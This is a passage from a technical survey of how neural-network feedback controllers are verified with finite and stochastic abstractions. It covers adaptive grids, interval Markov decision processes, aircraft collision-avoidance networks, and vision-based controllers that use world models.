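Non-uniform grids use narrow cells only where the task or the dynamics require them. For x⁺ = 2x on [1, 16], suppose the permitted error rises from 0.5 at 1 to 3 at 13. A uniform limit would have to be 0.5 everywhere and would require 32 states, whereas Coppola and colleagues need 8. Their program groups sampled transitions into cells, uses a logic solver to decide how large a set each modelled state must represent, and has a solver look for states that break the conditions. It then adds any such state to the sample. The resulting models were up to 50 per cent smaller than grids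 based on Lyapunov functions. The method requires a hard solver query, which the solver usually answers quickly only when there are fewer than six to eight variables and the polynomials have degree below four.

In *S^3*, Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026) instead fix the number of cells and move their boundaries. Their method is for closed loops with a known controller, which may be a neural network. It measures how far the model's paths can stray from the real trajectories. The exact measure is slow to compute and has no usable gradient, so they replace it with a smooth estimate over a limited number of steps and improve the boundaries by gradient descent. A poor estimate can waste cells but cannot make the model unsound, because the program computes conservative successor bounds for the final boundaries. In three case studies, the estimate correlated strongly with the exact measure and helped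 reduce spurious behaviour.

In Peper and colleagues' method, each cell boundary runs across the whole region, so making cells narrow near one obstacle also makes them narrow all along the same line. The method also requires the dynamics to be at least twice differentiable, which rules out the kinks that ReLU networks introduce.

For monotone plants, *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) uses two models on the same grid to bound how much could be gained by adding cells. The pessimistic model yields a controller that works on the real plant, while the optimistic model serves only for comparison. The largest set of states that any controller can keep safe lies between the two results, so a narrow gap means that finer cells would gain little. With 20 × 14 cells and 10 actions, the gap was still clearly visible. At a finer precision, the pessimistic result covered almost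 all of the largest safe set.

Lazy construction keeps the same cells but computes transitions between them only where the search needs them. The pendulum controller of Jin and colleagues, for example, reached only about 1,100 cells. Some methods listed by Coppola and colleagues work backwards from the goal and cover only states from which the plant can reach it. The saving depends on the starting set and goal, so changing either requires a new search. It also disappears when the closed loop visits most of the region.

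### Decomposition and symmetry

Decomposing a system into smaller models reduces the exponent in the cell count. At 40 cells per coordinate, one model with six coordinates needs 4.1 billion cells, but two models with three coordinates each need only 128,000 in total. Each smaller model has to represent the other part of the system as a disturbance.

Suppose two copies of the running example affect each other, so that x⁺ = 1.2x + u + 0.1y, and likewise for y. While both are in [−2, 2], the added term is at most 0.2 in magnitude. It raises the largest bound of the four-cell model from 1.6 to 1.8, so both copies are still in [−2, 2] after the next step and, by induction, stay there forever. The proof needs two models of four cells each instead of one joint model of 16.

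Decomposition loses the connection between x and y. If the push can be 0.2 at any time, we cannot prove, even with exact bounds, that x gets closer to zero than 1/3, because the bound R must satisfy 0.4R + 0.2 ≤ R. Yet both copies actually converge to zero. The builder can repeat the argument with the smaller bound on y, but only if the first round succeeds. With a coupling of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the bound rises to 2.2 and the four-cell proof fails, although the real pair is still safe.

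Symmetry lets one calculation be reused for many cells. The vehicle in the maze moves the same way wherever it stands, so its successors from one position can be shifted to give those from any other. The grid has 91,035 cells, one for each combination of 2,601 positions and 35 headings. With 49 actions, using the symmetry would reduce the number of successor bounds to compute from about 4.5 million to 35 × 49 = 1,715. The search still has to cover the full grid because the walls of the maze are not symmetric.

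A trained network may also break a symmetry of the plant. In the running example, both output weights have magnitude 0.8, but training might produce 0.79 and 0.81, and the negative cells would then need their own calculation. The designer can restore the symmetry by giving the network |x| and applying the correct sign to its action afterwards. This changes the controller, so it has to be done before verification.

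### Regions shaped by a neural network

A grid of boxes is not fitted to the shape of the dynamics. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe train a ReLU network N to approximate f in the plant's equation ẋ = f(x), then replace the grid with the regions on which N is linear. Each neuron in the first layer divides the space along a straight boundary of any orientation, and later layers add more cuts, so a dozen neurons can produce regions that follow the curvature of f.

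The training alternates with a proof. After the network has learned from a sample of states, a solver checks whether

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε

for every x in the region. If not, it returns a state that violates the bound, and training resumes with additional samples near that state. Once the bound holds, the system ẋ = N(x) + d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε contains every trajectory of the plant. The result is not a purely finite model, because the state continues to move continuously within each region, following a linear equation with a disturbance. This keeps the information about position that a grid discards.

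Abate and colleagues compared their method with Flow*, an established tool that computes reachable sets directly from the equations.

| Test system | Regions | Time with neural abstraction | Time with Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 8 | 215 s | 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 29 | 219 s | 62 s |
| Exponential | 12 | 308 s | failed after 1,034 s |
| Water tank | 6 | 49 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 12 | 19 s | no result |
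| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 32 | 59 s | no result |

The abstractions are tiny, but most of the computing time goes into proving the error bound, and Flow* is much faster on easy systems. The abstractions have the advantage on systems whose derivatives become infinite somewhere, which Flow* cannot handle. The proofs cover at most two units of time, and Abate and colleagues say that the number of coordinates and the size of the network both limit the method. None of their test systems included a learned controller.

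### Compressing the transition table

Memory often runs out before computing time does. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) keeps the grid but replaces its list of transitions with a small neural network. For each cell and action, the successors in the list form a box, and the network is trained to output the box's centre and radius.

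A trained network makes errors, and an error could remove a transition. But the list of pairs is finite, so a program can run the network on all of them and record the largest error in the centre, e_c, and in the radius, e_r. Adding e_c + e_r to every radius makes each box large enough to contain all the original successors. A second network, corrected in the same way, computes predecessors for backward search.

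| Plant | Original table | Both networks | Time to compress | Time to synthesise a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 23 MB | 488 kB | 1.1 h | 4 min |
| Car, 4 coordinates | 5.6 GB | 488 kB | 7.4 h | 21 min |
| Car, 5 coordinates | 364 GB | 488 kB | 50 h | 5.2 h |

The largest table would not have fitted into the 100 GB of memory on Majumdar and colleagues' machine. The correction enlarges every box by the network's largest error anywhere, so it adds spurious transitions even where the network is accurate. For the car with five coordinates, this margin was about 0.02, which is small compared with the cell width of 0.2 but can still extend a box into neighbouring cells along each coordinate.

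The correction preserves everything in the original table, including any mistakes. In these experiments the table came from sampled trajectories, so it was correct only with a stated confidence. The method also reduces the working memory needed, but not the number of cells. The program must first compute every transition and store it on disk, and the number of transitions still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

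## Systems with random disturbances

The margins for disturbances described so far assume a known limit on the size of the disturbance. Engineers often model wind and similar effects with a normal (Gaussian) distribution instead, which makes very large disturbances unlikely but possible. Every cell in the worst-case grid then gets an arrow to every other cell, including the unsafe ones, so the grid is useless because the search reports danger for every controller.

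Suppose the running example becomes x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, where w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. As calculated earlier, the real loop tolerates pushes of up to 1.2, and this noise exceeds 1.2 in magnitude in about 1.6 per cent of steps. It is therefore more useful to calculate the probability that the loop stays in [−2, 2] for a given number of steps. The number of steps matters because the chance of leaving at the next step is at least 0.00006 from every state in that interval, so the loop is certain to leave eventually.

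### Building the interval model

With the controller in place, x⁺ = 0.4x + w, so the next state is normally distributed around 0.4x. The chance that it lies outside [−2, 2] is

1 − Φ((2 − 0.4x)/0.5) + Φ((−2 − 0.4x)/0.5),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This chance is about 0.0007 at x = 1 and rises to about 0.008 at x = 2. The cell [1, 2] therefore has no single probability of leaving, and the model has to store a range.

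An interval Markov decision process stores such a range for every pair of cells. The construction has three steps:

1. Divide the region into cells, and treat everything outside it as one unsafe cell that the model never leaves.
2. For each pair of cells q and q′, find the smallest and largest probability, over all states x in q, that the next state lies in q′. If the controller is still to be chosen, do this for each action.
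3. Store the two numbers as an interval. If they are hard to compute exactly, store a lower value for the first and a higher value for the second.

The model allows every probability distribution that respects the intervals. These include the true distribution from each state in the cell, so the model is sound. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice among these distributions as the move of an opponent called nature, and a guarantee must hold whatever nature chooses.

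If cells again stand for distances from zero, two are enough for the running example.

| Current distance | Next distance 0 to 1 | Next distance 1 to 2 | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.882 to 0.955 | 0.045 to 0.117 | 0.00006 to 0.0007 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.655 to 0.882 | 0.117 to 0.337 | 0.0007 to 0.0082 |

These intervals use the exact formula for the closed loop. If the builder bounds 1.2x and u separately, the mean of the next state from [1, 2] can lie anywhere in [−0.4, 1.6], and the upper bound on the chance of leaving rises from 0.8 per cent to 21 per cent. A loose bound on the network was harmless for this cell in the worst-case model, but with noise it makes the estimate far too high.

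### Bounding the risk over several steps

Let p_k(q) be an upper bound on the chance of leaving within k steps from cell q. It starts at p₀ = 0 for every cell inside the region, and it is always 1 for the outside cell. Each further step computes

p_{k+1}(q) = max Σ γ(q′) p_k(q′),

where the sum runs over all cells q′ and the maximum over all distributions γ that the intervals allow. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower bound. This procedure is called robust value iteration. If the controller is still to be chosen, each step also picks the action with the best guarantee.

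Finding the worst distribution requires only sorting. The program first gives every cell its smallest allowed probability, then hands out the rest, starting with the most dangerous cell and filling each to its upper limit. From the outer cell of the running example, it raises the outside cell to 0.0082 and the outer cell to 0.337, which leaves 0.655 for the inner one. The bound for two steps is therefore

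0.0082 × 1 + 0.337 × 0.0082 + 0.655 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.0114.

The next table carries this on to ten steps and repeats the calculation with cells half as wide.

| Starting distance | Chance of leaving in 1 step | Chance of leaving within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.07 to 0.82% | 0.2 to 2.6% |
| 1 to 1.5 (halved cells) | 0.07 to 0.26% | 0.2 to 0.9% |
| 1.5 to 2 (halved cells) | 0.26 to 0.82% | 0.4 to 1.5% |

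The real chance over ten steps is about 0.3 per cent from a distance of 1 and 1.1 per cent from a distance of 2. The upper bounds are higher because the model allows the state to be at the worst point of its cell at every step. This overestimate accumulates over long periods. Over 1,000 steps from a start near zero, the upper bound is 84 per cent with the wide cells and 46 per cent with the halved ones, while the real chance is about 22 per cent.

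### Adding one error term at the end

An older approach takes each transition probability from the centre of the cell, computes a single answer, and then allows for the error with one separate term. Let T(B | x) be the probability of moving from x into a set B, and suppose that a constant L satisfies

|T(B | x) − T(B | y)| ≤ L|x − y|

for all sets B and all states x and y. No state is farther than h/2 from the centre of a cell of width h, so each step adds at most Lh/2 to the error. After k steps the error is at most kLh/2.

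In the running example, L is 0.4/(0.5√(2π)), or about 0.32. With cells of width 1, the error term for ten steps is 1.6. Since probabilities never exceed 1, this bound is uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.01 takes about 640 cells across [−2, 2], which gives the probability to within one percentage point either way. The interval model above needed only eight cells to bring the bounds within about 1.1 points of each other. The single error term is so large because L is calculated for the worst place in the region and the worst set B, and the full error is added at every step, even when the state is far from danger.

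The formula does let the builder calculate the necessary cell width before building anything. *NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) chooses its grid this way. It trains a network, runs it at the centre of each cell, and builds a model that contains only the network's output action and others close to it. It then searches this model to produce the final controller. Sun and Shoukry report speed-ups of more than 50 and sometimes 100 times on high-dimensional systems. These come from leaving out most actions and do not depend on how the error is bounded.

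### A neural network as the model of the plant

If the plant's equations are unknown, engineers can train a network to predict the next state and add Gaussian noise to its prediction. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, build interval models of such systems. They first change coordinates so that the noise is independent and equally strong along each axis. The probability of landing in a box is then a product of one-dimensional terms like those in the running example.

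For each cell, linear relaxation gives a box containing every prediction the network can make from that cell. The probability of landing in a target cell is highest when the prediction is as close as possible to the target's centre in every coordinate, and lowest when it is as far away as possible. The program can therefore find the upper and lower bounds on this probability by checking a few points instead of solving an optimisation problem for each pair of cells. After each round, it splits the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty.

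| Task | Network | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 coordinates, visit two kinds of region and avoid obstacles | small | 1,500 | 65 s |
| Car with 3 coordinates, overtake an obstacle | small | 10,000 | 36 min |
| 5 coordinates, reach a goal and avoid obstacles | 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 15,000 | 2 h |

For the car, a uniform grid as fine as the smallest cells would have needed about five times as many cells. The computed probabilities apply to the network with its noise. As with the learned models discussed earlier, they apply to the physical car only if the model includes a proven bound on the network's error.

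### Collision probabilities for aircraft networks

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applied a related method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) Each of the nine networks corresponds to one possible previous advisory and has five hidden layers of 25 neurons. The inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time τ until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A near mid-air collision occurs if they are then within 100 feet vertically.

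The noise in this model has finitely many outcomes. Each second the intruder accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, with equal probability. The advised aircraft responds one second late, and one time in five it accelerates in the direction opposite to its advisory. A worst-case analysis would have to assume that it does so every time. (A later section compares proofs for aircraft networks that do not use probabilities.)

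For each cell c, a verifier finds the set A_c of advisories that the network could give somewhere in the cell. If outcome i has probability p_i and can lead to the cells in C_i, the bound on the collision probability is

Pr(c) = max over a in A_c of Σ_i p_i · max over c′ in C_i of Pr(c′).

Here C_i depends on the advisory a. The formula takes the worst advisory and, for each outcome of the noise, the worst cell it can lead to.

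The program starts with one large cell and splits cells where more than one advisory is possible. It first runs the network at a cell's corners, which often shows that a split is needed without a call to the verifier. This stage took 11 minutes for the full problem, compared with an estimated four and a half hours on a uniform grid. Katz and colleagues then tested further splitting rules on a simpler version in which the intruder always starts descending at 90 feet per second. One rule splits a cell if a single outcome can lead to cells whose risks differ by more than a threshold. Another splits a cell if the possible advisories differ in risk.

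| Cells split because of | Cells | Time | Bound at τ = 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several possible advisories | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also successors that differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Also successors that differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Also successors that differ by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also advisories that differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

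Knowing the network's decisions precisely therefore did not help until the cells were also small enough to track the aircraft. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have had 236 million cells.

For the full problem, the collision probability is below 0.0605 from every state at τ = 40 seconds. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Simulations of selected encounters gave somewhat lower values with the same pattern, so the assumed pilot behaviour, rather than the grid, seems to account for much of the risk. Six per cent is far too high for an aircraft in service, but it applies to the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending fast, and to a pilot who often does the opposite of what the system advises. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores, and all of it would have to be repeated for a different pilot model.

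### Tighter models than plain intervals

Probability intervals for single cells lose information about groups of cells. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which the noise falls into one of five ranges, each with probability 1/5. One range always takes the state into cell 5 or cell 6, so the chance of landing in one of the two is at least 1/5, but each cell's interval begins at 0. The interval model therefore allows a distribution that avoids both cells, which is impossible in the real system.

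Their remedy, called a set-valued model, records which cells each range of noise can lead to. If noise range c has probability P(c) and can lead to the cells in q_c, the guaranteed chance of success is updated by

p_{k+1}(q) = Σ_c P(c) · min over q′ in q_c of p_k(q′).

Katz and colleagues use the same rule for their finite list of accelerations, but they take a maximum because they bound the chance of failure. Gracia and Lahijanian extend the rule to continuous noise and prove that the result is always at least as tight as that of an interval model built from the same cells and noise ranges.

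The table gives the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success. The times include both building the model and computing the bounds.

| Test system | Cells | Gap with intervals | Gap with sets | Time with intervals | Time with sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle, 2 coordinates | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 19 min | 5 min |
| Wheeled vehicle, 3 coordinates | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 13 min | 28 min |
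| Heating in four rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 2 min | 7 min |

For the vehicle with three coordinates, the guaranteed probability of success, averaged over a sample of starting cells, was 0.48 with intervals and 0.71 with sets. In simulation the two controllers succeeded in 88 and 91 per cent of runs, well above even the tighter guarantee. Gracia and Lahijanian also tried adding intervals for groups of cells to the ordinary model. This helped less and required solving a linear program at every update, and the computation exceeded a six-hour limit with finer noise ranges on the same vehicle.

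Both models compared in the proof and the experiments divide the noise into ranges. When the noise is Gaussian and added to the next state, as in the running example, one can instead compute the intervals by exact integration, which may make them tighter than those compared here. The set-valued model is most clearly useful when the noise enters the plant in a more complicated way.

### Estimating the intervals from data

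If neither the plant nor the distribution of its noise is known, the intervals have to come from recorded steps. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* requires a Lipschitz constant and proceeds as follows for each cell and action:

1. Collect the recorded steps that start in the cell and use roughly that action.
2. Widen each recorded successor into a box, using the Lipschitz constant, so that the box contains the successors of all states in the cell under the same noise.
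3. Count how many boxes lie entirely inside the target cell and how many at least touch it.
4. Turn the first count into a lower bound on the transition probability and the second into an upper bound, using standard confidence limits for proportions.

Showing that a failure is rare takes a lot of data. Suppose each bound may be wrong with a probability of one in a million, and none of 1,000 boxes from a cell touches the unsafe set. The upper bound on the probability of entering the unsafe set from that cell is still 1.4 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 13,800 recorded steps from that cell alone, again with no box touching the unsafe set.

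The factored model estimates each coordinate of the next state separately. With n coordinates and κ cells along each, an ordinary interval model stores up to 2κ²ⁿ numbers per action, while the factored one stores 2nκⁿ⁺¹. For three coordinates and 40 cells along each, that is 8.2 billion compared with 15 million. With fewer bounds, each can also use a larger share of the permitted error probability, which makes the intervals narrower. In experiments on systems with up to four coordinates, the guaranteed probability of success rose by up to 25 percentage points, and memory use fell by a factor of up to 23. The model still has κⁿ cells, and it requires the noise to act independently on each coordinate. A gust that pushes a drone sideways and downwards at once breaks this assumption, unless a change of coordinates separates the two effects.

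### Requirements without a time limit

Some requirements have no deadline, such as the earlier rule that a robot with a low battery must eventually return to its charger. For these requirements, it matters whether a probability interval includes zero. Suppose the robot reaches the charger with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 at every step, and otherwise stays where it is. It is then certain to arrive eventually. If the interval is 0 to 0.1, the probability may be 0 at every step, and the robot may never arrive.

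Bahmani and colleagues call a model stable if every transition whose probability has a positive upper bound also has a positive lower bound. In a stable model, nature can change a transition's probability but cannot remove the transition, so the checker can use the same automata as for ordinary Markov decision processes. These include compact automata that make choices based on how the requirement will be met later. In an unstable model, nature can respond to such a choice by removing the transition it relied on. The problem becomes a game, and the automaton must be able to make its choices from the past alone, whatever nature does next.

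The interval model of the running example is stable because Gaussian noise gives every transition a positive probability. But intervals estimated from data are often unstable, because the lower bound is 0 whenever no box lies entirely inside the target cell.

The obvious way to solve the game is to list every extreme distribution that nature could choose, but their number can grow exponentially. In one family of examples from Bahmani and colleagues, a cell with 11 successors has 2,772 such distributions. For stable models, their algorithms avoid the list by repeatedly solving a small linear program to improve nature's strategy. One version is exact, and another, which uses value iteration, needs slightly less computation but has a small numerical error.

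## Controllers that act on camera images and other sensor readings

In the previous sections the network received the plant's state, either exactly or with a small error. Many learned controllers instead receive a camera image or a set of distance measurements, so the builder also has to work out which readings each state can produce.

Images have too many pixels for the builder to list every possible input, which is what Jia and Rinard did for the aircraft networks. Even if each pixel of a 32 × 32 image could only be black or white, there would be about 1.8 × 10^308 possible images. The physical state often has only two to four coordinates, so builders usually keep the grid on the state and add an observation model. For each cell, this model gives a set containing every reading the sensor can produce there. Builders bound the network's action over that set and then compute successors as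 before.

### A sensor with a bounded error

Suppose the sensor in the running example reports y = x + e, where the error e is at most E in either direction. In the cell [1, 2], the reading lies in [1 − E, 2 + E], so the action lies between −1.6 − 0.8E and −0.8 + 0.8E. Adding 1.2x gives the bound on the next state:

[−0.4 − 0.8E, 1.6 + 0.8E].

This range stays within [−2, 2] as long as E ≤ 0.5. With E = 0.6, its upper end reaches 2.08 and the proof fails. The cell [0, 1] allows an error of up to 1, so the outer cells set the four-cell model's limit of 0.5.

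The real next state is 0.4x − 0.8e, so the loop tolerates errors up to 1.5. Halving the cell width raises the provable limit from 0.5 to 1. An engineer can also use the calculation in reverse to specify how accurate a sensor must be before choosing one. The sensor's error can be as large as 1 near the middle of the range, but only 0.5 near the edges.

### A laser scanner in a known map

A LiDAR scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of several laser beams. In a known map, the robot's position determines these distances, but no single simple formula gives them. A beam that hits a nearby box from one position may miss it from another, and the reading then jumps to the distance of the wall behind. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) chose cells of robot positions within which no such jump can occur.

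Suppose a beam points east towards a wall at x = 10. In front of the wall stands a box whose near side is at x = 6, between y = 2 and y = 4. West of the box, the robot measures 6 − x if its y coordinate is between 2 and 4, and 10 − x otherwise. The formula changes only along the two lines that run west from the corners of the box. The general construction is as follows:

1. From every corner of every obstacle, draw a line in the direction opposite to each beam until it hits something.
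2. Cut the workspace along these lines and along the edges of the obstacles.
3. In each of the resulting regions, every beam hits the same edge wherever the robot stands. Each reading is therefore a linear function of position plus a constant, and the program stores that function.

The cells combine these regions with a grid over the remaining coordinates, such as velocity. The robot's dynamics are linear and the controller is a ReLU network, so an exact solver can decide whether any state in one cell can move to another cell. The program starts with an arrow between every pair of cells and removes an arrow only when the solver proves the move impossible. To reduce the number of queries, it first checks groups of regions, formed using only a few of the beams. If the robot cannot reach a group, the program removes all the arrows into that group at once. It then searches backward from the obstacles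 to find the starting states from which the robot does not collide at any step.

The test system was a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions. The guarantee assumes an accurate map, stationary obstacles with straight sides, and exact distance readings. It also assumes that the robot never turns, because turning would change the directions of the beams. A bounded measurement error would be easy to include, since it only loosens the linear constraints.

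Manganaris and colleagues object to this whole approach. They call the assumption that a discrete model can faithfully represent the environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases", and add that such models are prone to combinatorial explosion.

The first part of the objection is only partly fair, because a finite abstraction need only contain the environment's behaviour, not resemble it closely. It does need a correct map, sensor model and dynamics, but so do methods without a grid. Manganaris and colleagues also criticise set propagation, the main such method, for relying on highly accurate models. The second part is harder to answer, because eight beams and twelve corners already produce 96 cuts, and dividing velocity into cells multiplies the number of regions. Testing groups of regions reduces the number of solver queries but not the number of cells.

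### Computing the image from the geometry of the scene

Standard network verifiers can check what happens when every pixel changes by a small amount. This is little help with a moving camera, because a slight turn can change every pixel by a lot. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead describes how each object in the scene moves.

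One of their tasks is Acrobot, a pair of linked arms. The first arm's picture rotates with its joint angle. The second arm's picture rotates with its own angle and also shifts to wherever the first arm ends. The program layers these pictures over the background, and for a single object each pixel is

α · object + (1 − α) · background,

where α is 1 if the object covers the pixel, 0 if it does not, and in between at the object's edge. When the joint angle is known only to lie in an interval, both α and the object's colour can vary. An existing tool called DeepG finds linear upper and lower bounds on each of them as functions of the angle. CROWN, described earlier, then combines the layers and carries the bounds through the network, and the plant's equations turn the bounds on the action into bounds on the next state.

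Estornell and colleagues tested this on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. They obtained useful bounds for several steps ahead. The bounds loosened over time, and for Acrobot they loosened fastest with the largest images. But each image size had its own trained controller, so the looseness may come from the controllers' behaviour as well as from the number of pixels.

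| Time to bound the image | 10 × 10 pixels | 50 × 50 pixels | 100 × 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 s | 1.13 s | 4.32 s |
| Cart and pole | 2.48 s | 5.96 s | 17.28 s |
| Acrobot | 2.34 s | 6.03 s | 26.20 s |

At 26 seconds per cell, computing the image bounds alone would take about three days for a grid of 10,000 cells. Smaller cells would probably take less time each, since DeepG is faster on narrower intervals.

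The guarantee covers every image that the geometric description can produce, which includes all of the controller's input in a simulator that draws its images this way. A physical camera also records shadows, reflections and blur, and Estornell and colleagues say real-world use would need a further guarantee linking the simulation to reality.

### World models that generate the image

Most real scenes cannot be broken down into a few rigid pictures. The alternative is to train a second network, called a world model, to generate the image from the state. The verifier then treats the world model, the controller and the plant as one system.

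Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to generate camera images from states. These networks also take random numbers as input, so that one state can produce different images. The random numbers have no physical meaning, but the verifier has to allow for every permitted value, so the set of possible images becomes much larger than the set the camera produces.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the random numbers from the image generator's input, so each state yields one image of 96 × 96 pixels. Their training penalises errors in the pixels that influence the controller most, which they identify by covering small patches of an image and measuring how much the action changes. It also penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and original images. In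 a task where a car must climb out of a valley, this second penalty reduced the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018, although the images became slightly less accurate. Across four simulated tasks, the bounds on the margin of safety or success were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

Geng and colleagues then split the set of starting states into cells and tried to prove each cell entirely good or entirely bad over 20 time steps. Some cells contain both good and bad starting states, so no bound can give a verdict until a cut separates the two. The program uses 1,000 simulations to predict where the boundary between them lies. Other cells are entirely good or entirely bad, but the bounds are too loose to show it. For these, the program tries halving the cell along each coordinate, simulates the loop from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two sequences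 of actions. It then cuts along the coordinate with the largest total. The program uses simulations only to choose where to cut, and every verdict comes from sound bounds.

The table shows how much of the starting set remained undecided after 400 seconds for tasks with two coordinates and 800 seconds for tasks with four.

| Task | Coordinates | Halving every coordinate | Best other rule | Action-guided cuts |
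|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 2 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 20.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 21.9% | 17.9% | 8.2% |
| Braking car | 4 | 80.6% | 61.0% | 55.6% |

Action-guided cuts helped most with the cart and pole. The cart's velocity barely affects the safety margin and can't be seen in a single image, but it changes the cart's position in the following images and therefore the later actions. A rule based only on the safety margin rarely cut along the velocity and left 63 per cent undecided.

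A world model with one image per state can miss actions that the real controller would take outdoors. At the same distance from an obstacle, a camera records different images at noon and at dusk, but the model contains only one of them.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores the variation but ties it to a physical quantity. In its emergency-braking task, the image depends on the distance to the obstacle and the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof therefore covers a stated range of conditions. The model that generates the images has about 29,000 parameters and trains in half a minute on images from a driving simulator. Its images scored 0.823 for structural similarity to held-out frames, where 1 means identical, while those from a GAN with 3.9 million parameters scored 0.489.

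The car starts up to 60 metres from the obstacle at up to 30 metres per second and must stop before hitting it. Akinwande and colleagues divided these starting states into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the program first simulates 5,000 starts to look for a crash. If it finds none, it computes bounds forwards in time and splits the cell where the bounds are too loose. It also works backwards from a crash to show that the states reached so far cannot lead to one. They compared their method with an earlier one by Cai, Fan and Bak.

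| Camera model | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly a third of these starting states lead to a crash even with full braking from the first moment, and these unavoidable crashes account for most of the crash cells. The backward calculation settled more than half of the safe cells for the GAN and about 90 per cent of those for the world model. Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row had not yet been analysed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

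For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the controller's original attention network, which estimated the distance, with a simpler convolutional one. In a separate test with ten GPU-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional one.

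### From the generated image to the real camera

Neither kind of world model has a proven bound on how much its images can differ from a real camera's. Geng et al. and Akinwande et al. both state that their guarantees hold only for the control loop that uses generated images. Even the images they used for comparison came from simulators.

In principle, a margin on the action could extend the proof from generated images to real ones. Suppose a camera replaces the sensor in the running example, and the action on a real image never differs by more than η from the action on the corresponding generated image. This difference acts like the disturbance in the earlier example, so the four-cell proof holds for any η up to 0.4. But the margin has to cover the worst image, and the published figures are averages. In the braking task of Geng and colleagues, the average difference was 0.025 on a scale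 from 0 to 1, which does not rule out a much larger error on a few images.

Testing individual images gives a weak guarantee for a long run. Akinwande and colleagues held back 2,487 images for testing. If all of them had stayed within the margin and were independent samples, we could say with 99.9 per cent confidence that at most 0.28 per cent of such images exceed the margin. But one braking run can use 238 images, so the chance that at least one exceeds it could still be as high as 66 per cent.

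Geng and colleagues suggest statistically bounding the difference between whole trajectories, but leave this to future work. Each run would count as one sample. About 6,900 runs without a violation would show, with the same confidence, that at most 0.1 per cent of runs exceed the margin. Collecting that many runs is easy in a simulator but expensive with a real car. The result would also apply only to conditions like those of the tests.

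### Replacing the camera with its error rates

If the controller estimates the state from the image and then acts on the estimate, the builder can leave the image out of the model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps keep an aircraft on the centre line while it taxis.

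They start from a set of images with known true states and count how often the network gives estimate y when the true state is s. If C(s, y) is that count, the estimated probability is

α(s)(y) = C(s, y) / Σ C(s, y′),

where the sum runs over all possible estimates y′. The controller's command depends only on the estimate, so the chance of moving from s to s′ is the total probability of the estimates whose commands lead there. This gives a Markov chain, a finite model with a fixed probability for each transition, and standard tools can compute the chance of leaving the taxiway. The size of the network makes no difference because the builder only has to run it. A forerunner, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), built such tables for TaxiNet from 11,108 test images.

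Watson and colleagues use a separate table for each lighting condition. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. A table that pooled equal numbers of both would give about 73 per cent, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones. Watson and colleagues also show how to combine the risks from stretches of driving under different conditions. If the aircraft has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a bright stretch and a 10 per cent chance in the dark stretch that follows, the total chance is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10, or 10.9 per cent. The full calculation uses matrices, because the second chance depends on the state in which the first stretch ends. Another rule bounds the risk when the order of the conditions is not known in advance. They also applied the method to a simulated racing car with LiDAR, treating left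 turns, right turns and straights as separate conditions.

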